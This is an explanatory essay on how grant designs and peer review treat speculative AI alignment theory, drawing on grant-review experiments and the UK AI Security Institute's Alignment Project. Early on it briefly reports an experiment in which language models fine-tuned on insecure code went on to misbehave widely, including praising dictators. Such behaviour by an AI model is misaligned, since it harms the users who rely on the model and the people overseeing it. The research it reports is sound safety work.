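# Grant designs intended to make speculative alignment theory fundable

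## What is speculative alignment theory, and why is it hard to fund?

Alignment research asks how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that methods that work on today's models may not hold up as systems grow more capable and autonomous. One response is empirical alignment work, which means running experiments on existing models, mostly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites one example, a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained language models on computer code with security holes. The models then behaved badly well outside coding, and among other things expressed admiration for dictators,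 as the researcher Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. Anyone with a suitable model can repeat the experiment to check the result.

Speculative alignment theory is theoretical or conceptual work on AI safety whose usefulness nobody can yet test on existing systems. Some of it is formal theory, which yields definitions and proofs that can be checked by experts in an established discipline, such as economics or complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs). For example, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that under certain assumptions a person can verify a very long computation by letting two AI systems argue over it and judging only a handful of its steps. The rest is conceptual work, which tries to define the problem before there is an agreed formalism for checking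 answers. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues against building powerful AI agents. Because the argument depends on what an agent is, the paper proposes three defining properties, including goal-directedness, each of which is a matter of degree.

There are competing answers. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of AI agent systems from the same month, traces the notion through cybernetics, software engineering and philosophy, reports that no definition is widely accepted, and does not choose one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), published twenty months later, offers a four-part definition that includes goals, memory and a "policy generator", and describes it as a conceptual decomposition that does not yet have a formal model.

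Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check the work, not by the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it falls outside his category because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. An idea can also leave the category over time. He counts the original 2018 proposal for debate between AIs as conceptual, but five years later a version of it was a theorem.

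### Four features that trouble a grantmaker

Grantmakers find it easiest to fund legible work, meaning work that an outsider can easily assess from plans, credentials, publications or measurable results. A new definition of agency is mostly not legible, unlike the insecure-code experiment.

Speculative alignment theory is hard to fund partly because feedback is slow or absent. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, point out that alignment researchers can't directly test the outcome they care about in this way, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. They study stand-ins instead, such as honesty tests. Theory is even harder to test. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in current debate experiments, models lose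 accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas the systems he worries about could keep arguing far longer. He thinks a funder can learn something about debate from today's models, but not enough.

Qualified judges are also scarce. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit then working mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoners. Open Philanthropy found the work "especially difficult to evaluate", set up an extensive review of five papers that MIRI rated among its best, and gave $500,000 despite strong reservations. MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable but suggested that the importance of the results might be hard to see from the papers alone. That may be true, but a group with unimportant results would say the same, and a funder without independent experts cannot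 tell the difference. When Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, it cited difficulty in judging technical quality as one reason the first grant had been small.

Speculative alignment theory also has no agreed standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp research tasks, such as proving a result, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. Experts reliably agree on what counts as correct in crisp tasks, but reasonable experts may differ on fuzzy ones. Dividing resources between research directions, which is the grantmaker's job, is also fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues class it among the tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. In conceptual research, as Carlsmith describes it, people think, argue and come to a view, and no later result shows who was right.

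Finally, success is rare, but its benefits could be large. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) describes the same pattern in science generally, where breakthroughs are unlikely, bring very large gains if they happen, and take a long time, with setbacks along the way. A common example is Katalin Karikó, whose work on messenger RNA led to two of the Covid-19 vaccines. *Funding Risky Research* (Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers, 2021) reports that she submitted more than 20 grant applications and failed repeatedly. Reviewers of one 2007 proposal complained of insufficient preliminary data.

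There are some reasons to doubt the analogy. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that her early applications may have been rejected because she had not yet solved a real problem, the body's immune response to the molecule. Nobody writes about the applicants who were also rejected and deserved it. And a theory of agency may never get the kind of decisive experiment that messenger RNA eventually had.

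### Why formal theory is easier to fund than conceptual work

The debate proof shows how a discipline can help a grantmaker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set up two provers, A and B, who argue before a much weaker verifier. All three can consult an oracle that stands in for human judgement. If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, an honest A must get the verifier to accept with a probability fixed above one half, whatever B does. If it is no, an honest B must keep that probability below one half, whatever A does. The dishonest side may use unlimited computing time and the honest side may not, because the aim is to make telling the truth easier than lying.

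In the simplest case, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. If a machine can solve the problem in T steps using an amount S of memory, the theorem guarantees that a debate exists in which the provers need time on the order of T log T, the verifier needs time on the order of S log T, and the number of questions to the human stays constant however large T becomes. In the paper's illustration, a human rater of a legal contract would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand.

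A complexity theorist with no opinion about AI risk can check all of this. A computer can check part of it, because the team also wrote out a main theorem, for the harder case in which human judgement is random, in Lean 4, a program that verifies proofs line by line. Other researchers can then say exactly what they have added. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that the 2023 result removed the 2018 assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, but covered fewer problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies the same kind of question for protocols with a single prover.

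When alignment theory builds on an established field, the main benefit to a funder is a supply of referees. Mathematicians and economists can confirm that a result is correct and new, and they can vouch for its author. When UK AISI backed Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT to apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI, anyone could tell that the applicants were serious economists without having a view on superintelligence. Someone who proposes a new account of agency has no comparable profession to check the work or vouch for them.

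But referees of this kind check only the mathematics. The debate theorems assume that AI systems can write out reasoning that careful human analysis could judge, and complexity theory cannot establish that future systems will. A commenter in the forum discussion *Alignment is almost exactly opposite of abstract math?* makes the general point that a paper's mathematics can be valid while its connection to reality remains much harder to check. MIRI's agent-foundations work also had theorems, but they did not remove Open Philanthropy's difficulty. Carlsmith classes some of that work, on reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out, as conceptual research. A funder who relies on disciplinary referees will therefore tend to get theory that the disciplines already recognise, which may not be the theory that alignment needs.

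### Ordinary review, step by step

In ordinary review, several reviewers score each written proposal, and the funder pays for those with the highest average scores. The process begins with a call, in which the funder announces what it wants. The call influences what applicants propose. Open Philanthropy (2025), for instance, starred its favourite topics in a list of 21 and advised applicants who could choose between topics to avoid those marked with a dagger. The lack of an agreed standard first causes difficulty at this stage, because a funder can describe an experiment it would like to see, but a problem that nobody has yet formulated is hard to list.

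The applicant then writes a proposal with a plan, a timetable and preferably some early results. An experimenter can attach a pilot study, but a theorist finds out slowly whether an idea works, and one who could already say which definition will work would have done most of the project. The theorist's application therefore looks weak compared with the others.

The scarcity of judges also affects how proposals are scored. Franzoni and Veugelers report that the average panel member for the European Research Council's starting grants looks at more than 100 proposals per call, and that reviewers under such loads may fall back on publication records. A single score for "impact" makes matters worse because it mixes how valuable a result would be with how likely it is. A project with a 2 per cent chance of a benefit worth 100 has an expected value of 2, while one with an 80 per cent chance of a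 benefit worth 1 has an expected value of 0.8. A reviewer with a scale from 1 to 6 and no separate box for probability will probably still give the first project a low score, and nobody who reads the form later will know that she saw the possible benefit of 100.

The funder ranks proposals by their average scores, often after a panel meeting where reviewers try to agree. Reviewers have no shared standard for speculative work, so they disagree about it. A proposal with scores of 6, 6, 2 and 2 averages 4 and loses to one with 5, 4, 4 and 4, which averages 4.25 even though no reviewer thought it exceptional. Panels also tend to judge proposals one at a time. If one project in fifty succeeds, a funder has to consider the fifty together, and a ranked list doesn't help it decide how many speculative projects to fund.

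The last difficulty comes when the grantee reports results and the funder decides whether to renew the grant. After two years, a good theorist may have only a list of failed definitions and the reasons they failed. Colleagues might value that list highly, but to an outsider it can look as if the grant produced nothing. Applicants who expect this have reason to propose safer work from the start.

Franzoni and Veugelers describe many parts of this mechanism as possible rather than proved explanations of caution in science. Ordinary review also rejects plenty of speculative work because the work is bad. In *Funding risky research*, Franzoni (2023) attributes the problem to too few risky proposals and ill-equipped agencies as well as cautious selection, so a panel more willing to take risks would still be limited to the applications it receives.

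### Who decides, and how the money is paid

Every grant design determines who chooses the work and on what terms the researcher is funded. In ordinary review, a group chooses the work and the grant usually pays for a fixed project. Each of the five designs proposed as remedies changes who chooses, the terms of funding, or both.

| Design | Who decides | How the money is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Theory calls and expert panels | A group of specialists, comparing theory with theory | Usually for a described project |
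| Programme directors | One person with a budget and personal authority | For projects that the director can redirect or stop |
| Independent small grantmakers | Many individuals, each acting alone | Usually in small grants |
| Payment in stages | Anyone | In portions, each dependent on stated conditions |
| Long grants to people | Anyone | For years, with freedom to change the project |

Changing who makes funding decisions addresses the shortage of judges and the demand for consensus. A specialist panel brings in better-informed reviewers. A programme director can act on a hunch about a proposal that would be rejected if reviewers' scores were averaged. Having several independent grantmakers, including regrantors, who give away a donor's money on their own judgement, makes it more likely that someone will recognise a proposal's value. None of these changes provides earlier evidence of whether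 a theory is right, and a confident director can be wrong for years.

Two designs change the terms of payment to deal with how long speculative theory can take to show results, and they do so in opposite ways. Payment in stages limits the loss on a project that fails, because the grant continues past each checkpoint, or stage gate, only if stated conditions are met. This requires some sign of progress at each gate, which speculative theory often lacks. Long, person-based funding doesn't require these signs, so the funder must judge the researcher's talent well at the start and may find out late that it judged badly.

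Some funders combine the two choices. DARPA, the American defence research agency, gives its programme managers wide authority and commonly pays in stages, so its successes do not show which choice was responsible.

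## Does ordinary grant review penalise speculative work?

All five designs assume that ordinary review rejects speculative proposals it should fund. The closest tests of that assumption come from medicine, where researchers ran experiments on the reviewers in real grant competitions.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, redesigned the first round of a seed-grant competition for research on endocrine disease at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals, each from a single scientist. The team recruited 142 medical researchers, some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. They did not know who had written a proposal or who else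 was scoring it.

A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical subjects. The team measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of those terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. With other differences held constant, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel one, a gap about as large as the standard deviation of all the scores. Most of the fall came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

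The figure is weaker than it looks. The team could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel the proposal was, so it had to adjust for topic, the applicant's publications and features of the text. It had the data to do this for only 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Without adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero. Boudreau and colleagues reply that adding controls generally made the estimate more negative, which one would not expect if some hidden flaw in the novel proposals explained the result. But a long list of adjustments can distort a comparison of 50 proposals, and someone who trusts the raw scores more would conclude that reviewers barely reacted to novelty.

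Even solid evidence of a penalty would not show that the reviewers were wrong, because nobody in the study observed how good the proposals were. In an earlier version of the paper, Boudreau and colleagues traced only a minority of the penalty to doubts about whether novel projects were feasible. They think experts mostly misread unfamiliar ideas by interpreting them through what they already know. They also concede that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average.

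The trial's other result is more reliable because the trial assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, with a difference of about one point between the closest possible and the farthest possible. This is probably because experts see more of a proposal's problems. If the school had ranked proposals by only the closest expert's score, the average proposal would have moved 32 places out of 150.

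So a specialist reviewer may be better informed about theory and still give it lower marks. This does no harm if the same specialists score every proposal in a competition, but it could do a lot if theorists score the theory, generalists score the experiments and the funder puts all the scores in one list.

### When reviewers see each other's scores

Panels usually discuss proposals before they settle on a score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how other reviewers' opinions affect scores in two competitions, one on computational approaches to health problems and one on the microbiome. In total, 369 reviewers produced 761 evaluations of 97 proposals. After entering a score, most reviewers saw a range of invented scores attributed to other experts and could then revise their own.

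Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by an average of 0.76 points, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Each scale had eight or nine points. If two reviewers give a proposal 8 and 4, its average score is 6. If each then moves by the amount in the experiment, the average drops to about 5.85. A proposal on which both reviewers agreed would keep its score, so discussion alone would slightly lower the contested proposal's score relative to the other.

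The asymmetry is less secure than the headline numbers imply. In the first competition, reviewers who had given very high scores could only be shown lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could only be shown higher ones. When Lane and colleagues kept only the 430 middling scores, whose reviewers could have been shown either, the simplest comparison gave a cut of 0.63 and a rise of 0.56, which are nearly equal. The difference was larger when they compared reviewers who had started from the same score, with a cut of 0.66 and a rise of 0.50.

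The written comments from the microbiome competition help explain the pattern. Reviewers who had seen lower scores went back to the proposal and looked for weaknesses. About 85 per cent of their comments dealt with the evaluation criteria, compared with 74 per cent of comments from those who had seen higher scores. In many of the remaining comments, reviewers said only that they stood by their judgement or agreed with the others.

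The experiment supports the claim that discussion favours proposals with few visible weaknesses over proposals with large strengths and large weaknesses. Early theory proposals usually have many visible weaknesses, but the experiment did not measure novelty, so it can't show that discussion hurts novel work in particular.

### Do scientists want safer projects than funders do?

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists asked to allocate funding preferred proposals that split reviewers to ones that everyone rated as good, which suggests that reviewers themselves do not dislike risk. They asked 313 biomedical researchers, all of whom had held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to rank proposals for funding in groups of four. Each proposal had thirty invented reviewer scores and the title and abstract of a real grant. NIH itself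 ranks proposals almost entirely by their average score.

The scientists cared mostly about the average too, but they also liked disagreement. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Under ordinary review, the proposal with scores of 6, 6, 2 and 2 loses to the one with 5, 4, 4 and 4 because its average is 0.25 points lower. But its variance is 4, against about 0.2 for its rival. To the scientists, that extra disagreement is worth nearly 0.4 points, so the divisive proposal would win.

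Still, the scientists only mildly preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about. A rise of one standard deviation in a proposal's average score increased its chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while the same rise in the variance of its scores added only 1.8 points. The preference for disagreement was stronger when the topic was close to the scientist's own research and almost vanished when it was far from it. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to scores from their own study and three earlier grant review exercises, about 4 to 6 per cent of funding decisions changed, or about 10 per cent with the preferences of the closer experts.

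These results are compatible with the medical school trial. The reviewers in that trial gave scores, while Carson's scientists decided how to use other people's scores. The same person could mark down an unfamiliar idea as a reviewer but pick a proposal that divides the panel as a funder. If so, a funder could make its portfolio somewhat bolder by changing how it combines scores, without finding bolder reviewers. Carson and colleagues also found little sign that one bad score counted for more than one good score, which fits poorly with the negativity that Lane and colleagues observed, although the tasks differed.

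The grants were imaginary, however, so the scientists had nothing at stake, and only about 9 per cent of those whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed the experiments. In a companion experiment, 250 other scientists chose a portfolio of four projects and then learned that the budget had changed. They tended to drop a project that reviewers disagreed about when the budget was cut, but showed no special interest in adding one when it grew.

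Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for familiar ones. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues studied peer review at 49 journals in *Is novel research worth doing?*, and the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* reports that reviewers there did not disagree more about novel manuscripts either. These results count against the usual explanation that speculative proposals lose because they split the panel. A funder who rewards disagreement will therefore fund different projects, but may not fund more speculative ones.

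### Late recognition

Reviewers also look at an applicant's record, and there is better evidence of a handicap here. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed the citations of 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They counted an article as novel if it combined earlier knowledge in new ways. They found that highly novel papers had 40 per cent higher odds than comparable papers of being among the 1 per cent most cited in their field and year, which would raise a 1 per cent chance to about 1.4 per cent.

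According to VoxEU's *Bias against novelty science*, a summary of the study, highly novel papers were more likely to be big hits only from the fourth year after publication. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain that advantage, but standard citation measures often stop after two or three. Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor, or average citation rate, 18 per cent lower. A committee that judges a theorist two years into a grant by recent citations and journal names would therefore tend to underrate novel work, even if every member liked novelty.

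The study covers only published papers, so it leaves out ideas that were abandoned for lack of money. It uses citations, which measure influence, and an influential definition can still be wrong. The results of novel papers also varied more, so a funder who backed only a few might well have picked only unsuccessful ones.

Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that journal review favours novel work when it is well connected to the existing literature. But as Lane and colleagues note, journal reviewers look for faults in finished papers, whose strengths are largely visible, whereas grant reviewers have to forecast strengths that don't exist yet. A complexity theorist is in the grant applicant's position until the proof is complete, and can expect the treatment that journals give only after that.

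### What carries over to alignment theory

The finding about late citation probably carries over best, since it covers all disciplines and depends on how slowly other researchers take up an idea. The reaction to colleagues' lower scores may carry over too, since it doesn't seem specific to medicine and scientists in many fields learn to show their competence by finding faults. This reaction matters only where reviewers see each other's scores, so a funder can avoid it by collecting scores separately and not changing them afterwards.

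The novelty penalty is much harder to apply to alignment theory. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by new combinations of established medical terms. By a similar measure, the debate theorems would count as novel because they join complexity theory to the supervision of AI systems. A new account of what an agent is might not, since philosophers, economists and engineers have combined the same few words for decades. The measure would count some formal theory as novel but miss much of the conceptual work, which grantmakers find hardest to assess.

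Unlike medical research, which is eventually tested, a theory of agency may never be. Reviewers then have less evidence to judge it by, which could make the penalty larger than in medicine but could also make caution more reasonable.

The medical experiments used anonymous proposals, many independent scores and awards based on averages, but alignment funders do not always review work this way. Open Philanthropy knew whose work it was assessing when it had MIRI's papers reviewed, so if it undervalued that work, averaging across a blind panel wasn't the cause. Hiding the applicant's name would not hide much in a field as small as agent foundations.

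### Bias or sound judgement?

Some researchers who favour agent foundations say that the large funders have moved away from it and now invest too little in theory generally. Their testimony draws on experience of which projects struggle to find money, but theorists also compete for that money, and rejected applicants rarely see the proposals that beat them. The history of MIRI's grants fits the complaint only partly, since Open Philanthropy's later grant was much larger than its first. A later fall in theory's share of grants would not prove the complaint right, because the number of people who want to run experiments on language models may have grown faster than the number who want to do theory.

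There is a good case that a preference for experiments is sound judgement. A funder with a limited budget has to compare theory with whatever else the money could buy. Years of work on idealised agents have not produced a method that developers can use to make a present-day system safe. Experimenters find out within months that an idea has failed and can move on, while a theorist may spend years refining a definition that was wrong from the start. Fast feedback allows many small corrections, which together can be worth more than a brilliant initial idea.

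Time pressure strengthens this case, because a theory is worth little if powerful systems arrive before it is ready. Suppose a theoretical programme needs fifteen years and a funder thinks there is a one in four chance of having that long. This cuts the programme's expected value to a quarter. To be the better choice, its benefit if completed in time would have to be more than four times that of an experimental project that will produce results in time regardless. A funder can reason this way without disliking novelty.

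MIRI's own conclusions appear to support the funders. In a January 2024 strategy update, the institute wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research. It continued technical work but had become more pessimistic that this work would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. MIRI knew its theoretical programme better than any reviewer could, and had good reason to defend it. It had also received substantial grants, so a lack of money explains at most part of the shift.

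But MIRI was pessimistic about the whole alignment field, including experimenters. Its argument is a reason to move money from research to policy, but not from theory to experiments. The argument also depends on how much time is left. If policy slowed AI development, slow theoretical work would become more valuable again, and a funder who expects decades rather than years could accept MIRI's whole account of its progress and still fund theory. MIRI is also only one institute with one family of ideas, so its disappointment is some evidence about agent foundations but much weaker evidence about other approaches, such as debate.

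Defenders of theory can answer the other points too. Debate went from a conceptual proposal in 2018 to a theorem five years later, which is slow by the standards of machine learning but not hopeless. Experiments do give quick feedback, but often about a stand-in for the real problem, so researchers may get accurate answers to the wrong question. Defenders also argue that the record is thin because few people have worked on the problem. That may be true, but it's dangerous for a funder to accept this argument without limit, since it would excuse any field that never produces anything.

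Counting rejected theory proposals can't show whether reviewers are biased, because bias and sound judgement would both lead to many rejections. If reviewers are biased against theory, theory proposals just below the cut-off should turn out better, on average, than experimental proposals just above it. If reviewers are judging well, the two groups should turn out about equally good. A funder could test this by awarding some borderline grants by lottery and asking judges who don't know the original scores to assess the results after five and ten years. This would work fairly well for formal theory, because judges can see whether other researchers have built on a theorem. For conceptual work, the judges might disagree as much as the original reviewers did.

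A quicker check is to ask reviewers, before they give an overall score, to estimate how valuable the project would be if it worked and how likely it is to work in time to matter. If a reviewer's estimates give a theory project a higher expected value than an experiment, but she scores the experiment higher, something other than expected value is affecting her score. If her estimates for theory are low, this check can't show whether she is right, but it does show which estimate to argue about. A similar check applies to funders who cite short timelines as a reason not to support theory. If funders who expect more time support no more theory than those who expect less, short timelines are not the real reason.

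## Do theory calls and expert panels protect theory?

A funder that wants more theory can name theoretical topics in its call and have experts in those topics judge the proposals. A complexity theorist who has never thought about AI safety can learn from the call that there is money for her kind of work and which problems the funder cares about. The expert judges matter later, when they have to decide whether a theory proposal's plan is vague because the applicant is careless or because the problem is hard.

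Neither step reserves money for theory, and doing so can matter more than either step. Suppose a funder can pay for six projects. Specialists give the three best theory proposals 6.5, 6 and 6, while other reviewers give the six best experiments between 7 and 8. If the funder ranks all the proposals together, every grant goes to an experiment. If it reserves two grants for theory, the two best theory proposals win even if the specialists score harshly, as the closest experts did in the medical school trial. The drawback is that the funder must pay for two theory projects even in a year when all the theory proposals are bad.

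### What experts know and what they favour

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied how NIH committees review grant applications. She found that reviewers knew more about work related to their own but also favoured it. The benefit of their extra knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their favouritism. A funder that tried to be fair by excluding reviewers who do related work might therefore choose worse projects.

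This seems to contradict the trial by Boudreau and colleagues, in which experts gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. But those reviewers scored anonymous proposals alone, whereas NIH committee members know who is applying and can argue for an application in a meeting. An expert may also see more faults in a proposal close to their own work and still want that field to get the money. So it is hard to predict whether a panel of theorists would be generous or severe towards theory, and the answer may depend on whether its members meet.

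In alignment theory, favouritism could decide which kind of theory gets funded. Complexity theorists would probably recognise a good theorem about debate and want more, but they have no special reason to support a philosopher's account of agency. Researchers in agent foundations would know the literature on agency, but also most of the applicants. Li could compare reviewers' preferences with the publications and citations that followed. A funder of conceptual work has no comparable measure, so it would struggle to tell whether a reviewer supports a proposal out of informed enthusiasm or loyalty to a colleague.

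### Golden tickets

A panel that averages its scores can still reject a proposal that one of its experts thinks is outstanding. A golden ticket avoids this by letting one reviewer fund a proposal alone. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10. Proposal A gets five 7s, and proposal B gets 10, 9, 5, 4 and 3. A's average is 7 and B's is 6.2, so the panel would choose A. If the reviewer who gave B a 10 has a golden ticket, she can fund B even if the other four object.

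The biomedical scientists in Carson and colleagues' study seemed to want a much smaller departure from averaging than this. At their rate of 0.1 points per unit of variance, B's variance of about 7.8 would be worth nearly 0.8 points, almost exactly the gap between B and A. They would find the choice close, while a ticket holder can ignore the low scores completely.

A ticket helps theory only if someone on the panel is enthusiastic about theory. Five experimenters with five tickets will probably use them on experiments that their colleagues disliked. Boudreau and colleagues found that novel proposals did not split reviewers more than familiar ones, so a speculative proposal may well get a 5 from every reviewer and have no champion. Tickets also make favouritism more dangerous, because a single friend on the panel can then get a proposal funded.

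The Danish foundation Villum Fonden uses golden tickets in the Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox ideas in science and technology. Its reviewers do not know who the applicants are, which should limit favours to friends. The programme shows that a funder can run tickets, but it is weaker evidence that tickets lead to better research, because the foundation combines them with anonymity and a call for unusual ideas. A proper test would compare projects funded only because of a ticket with the projects they displaced, but displaced projects often have no results to compare.

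### The Alignment Project's call

The UK's AI Security Institute gave theoretical fields a prominent place when it opened the Alignment Project in July 2025. The fund began with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, and offered most projects £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular academic disciplines, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most empirical. These range from information theory to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. The institute suggested that readers go straight to their own field, so a cryptographer could find relevant questions without first learning the vocabulary of AI safety.

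This arrangement suits formal theory better than conceptual work, which often belongs to no single discipline. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed projects on problems outside its list, but in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* it told every applicant to choose the priority area that the proposal mostly fell under. Some fields also had far more detailed questions than others. The institute said this mostly reflected what its team and collaborators had worked on, and asked applicants not to read it as a ranking. Even so, applying is easier in a field where the funder has already written out the problems.

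The UK AI Security Institute also recruited expert advisers to guide the fund's research focus. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, are theoretical computer scientists who publicly endorsed the search for provable guarantees. Others came from machine learning and psychology, and one, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Such advisers can help a funder decide which theoretical questions to ask, but they can protect a particular theory proposal only if they also judge proposals. The institute describes separate reviewers for that task.

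### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so roughly 95 per cent of the rejections came at the first stage. The institute mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board only at the second stage. If theory proposals needed experts to defend them, most may have been rejected before those experts saw them.

At the first stage of the UK AI Security Institute's process, applicants had 500 words to describe the problem, why it mattered, how they would solve it and what was new. They had another 500 words for deliverables and a timetable and 200 for the budget, and they listed their five most relevant pieces of earlier research. The institute's *How to apply* (2025) allowed one week between the deadline and the results. With 800 applications, reviewers would have had to assess more than 110 a day. Unless the institute took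 longer than planned or had very many reviewers, nobody could have spent long on an unfamiliar definition of agency.

The institute assessed these short applications on five criteria. Two hypothetical applicants illustrate how the criteria treat different kinds of theory. One is a mathematician who wants to extend the debate theorems to a wider class of problems. The other is a philosopher who wants to work out when several cooperating AI systems should count as one agent.

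| Criterion | Extending a debate theorem | Defining when several systems are one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Complexity theory is on the institute's list | Easy to connect with AI risk, but hard to state as a well-defined problem |
| Feasible | A series of smaller results makes a plan, though any of them may fail | The method is to propose definitions and look for counterexamples |
| Innovative | Yes, if the extension is more than incremental | Yes |
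| Actionable | A theorem that others can check | A definition, or an account of why several definitions failed |
| Team likely to deliver | Earlier theorems show ability | Earlier work is harder for an outsider to judge |

The philosopher has the most trouble with the feasibility criterion. The institute asked for clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and a realistic plan for achieving them within the timetable and budget. She cannot honestly promise a definition that works by next autumn, but she could offer to examine five existing definitions and publish a counterexample to each, which would be a sensible but more modest project. An applicant who understands the criteria will either lower her ambitions or describe a modest project while hoping to do the ambitious one. The mathematician has a similar problem, because nobody knows in advance whether a proof will work,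 but he can at least point to special cases he expects to solve along the way.

Actionability is harder to interpret because the institute published two versions of it. On its website, the institute asked for tangible outputs that could contribute to real-world applications, policy recommendations or the development and deployment of safe AI. In the guidance document, it asked only for tangible outputs in line with its research priorities. A theorem about debates with an idealised human judge easily meets the second version, but meets the first only if that version is read loosely. In both, the institute also asked applicants to explain how the work would have an impact and to consider the needs of industry or regulators.

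The philosopher could answer that regulators need to know who is responsible when several AI systems act together. That is reasonable, but a fluent writer could make a similar argument for almost any conceptual project. The criterion therefore allows conceptual work but favours applicants who can describe an early idea as if its uses were already clear. Only the innovation criterion directly favours her over a competent experimenter. If a reviewer gave her 5 out of 5 for innovation and 2 each for feasibility and actionability, she would have 9 points, while an experimenter with 3, 5 and 4 on the same criteria would have 12.

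### Research sponsors, the panel and the funders

Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, an adviser the institute assigned to them. This may help a theorist from another field more than anything in the call. An economist knows how to model incentives but may not know which assumptions about AI would make the model useful. A sponsor can tell her before the proposal is reviewed. Sponsors could also help people whose first short application was promising but naive about alignment.

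According to UK AISI, this work covered the applicants' budgets, execution plans and theories of change (the steps by which the research was supposed to reduce risk). Such help makes a proposal easier to follow. A good sponsor could translate a speculative idea into terms that reviewers understand, but a cautious one could persuade the applicant to replace it with a safer idea. The final proposal would look equally polished either way.

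Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the full applications. This rule guards against bias from a sponsor who has spent a month on a proposal, but it also denies a vote to the person who may understand the proposal best. The published rules gave no reviewer a golden ticket, which would have let one reviewer secure funding for a proposal regardless of the others' scores. A programme director, by contrast, could both help shape a proposal and choose it.

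The institute also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. By August 2026 it listed sixteen backers, including governments, AI companies and venture investors. Among that many, one might still fund a theory proposal that most of the others disliked, as could happen with a golden ticket. But if most backers prefer results they can soon use, separate criteria would give theory very few chances of funding compared with experiments.

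OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, said its money would not influence the selection process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI also said independent teams should explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". This is encouraging for theory, but it describes what one company wants, and OpenAI's staying out of selection does not ensure that such ideas get funded.

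### Which kinds of theory got through

The awards show that formal theory could pass the criteria. The economists Bergemann and Morris will use their grant to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also plan to study what happens when designers choose what a system remembers and forgets. The mathematical work on both questions can begin without experiments on a language model.

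Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won support for a project that combines theory with experiments. Developers train a model with an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts the model step by step, and it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test this method at a meaningful scale and examine whether predictability helps researchers steer training towards safer solutions. The theory came first, but the applicants could offer a test on working systems, which makes their proposal much easier to assess than one that offers only a definition.

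The third project that the institute used to illustrate its range began closer to conceptual work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, with Bengio as lead author, argued against building powerful agents, and the system grew out of that argument. The grant pays for the system, which suggests that a conceptual idea can win money once someone has turned it into a design.

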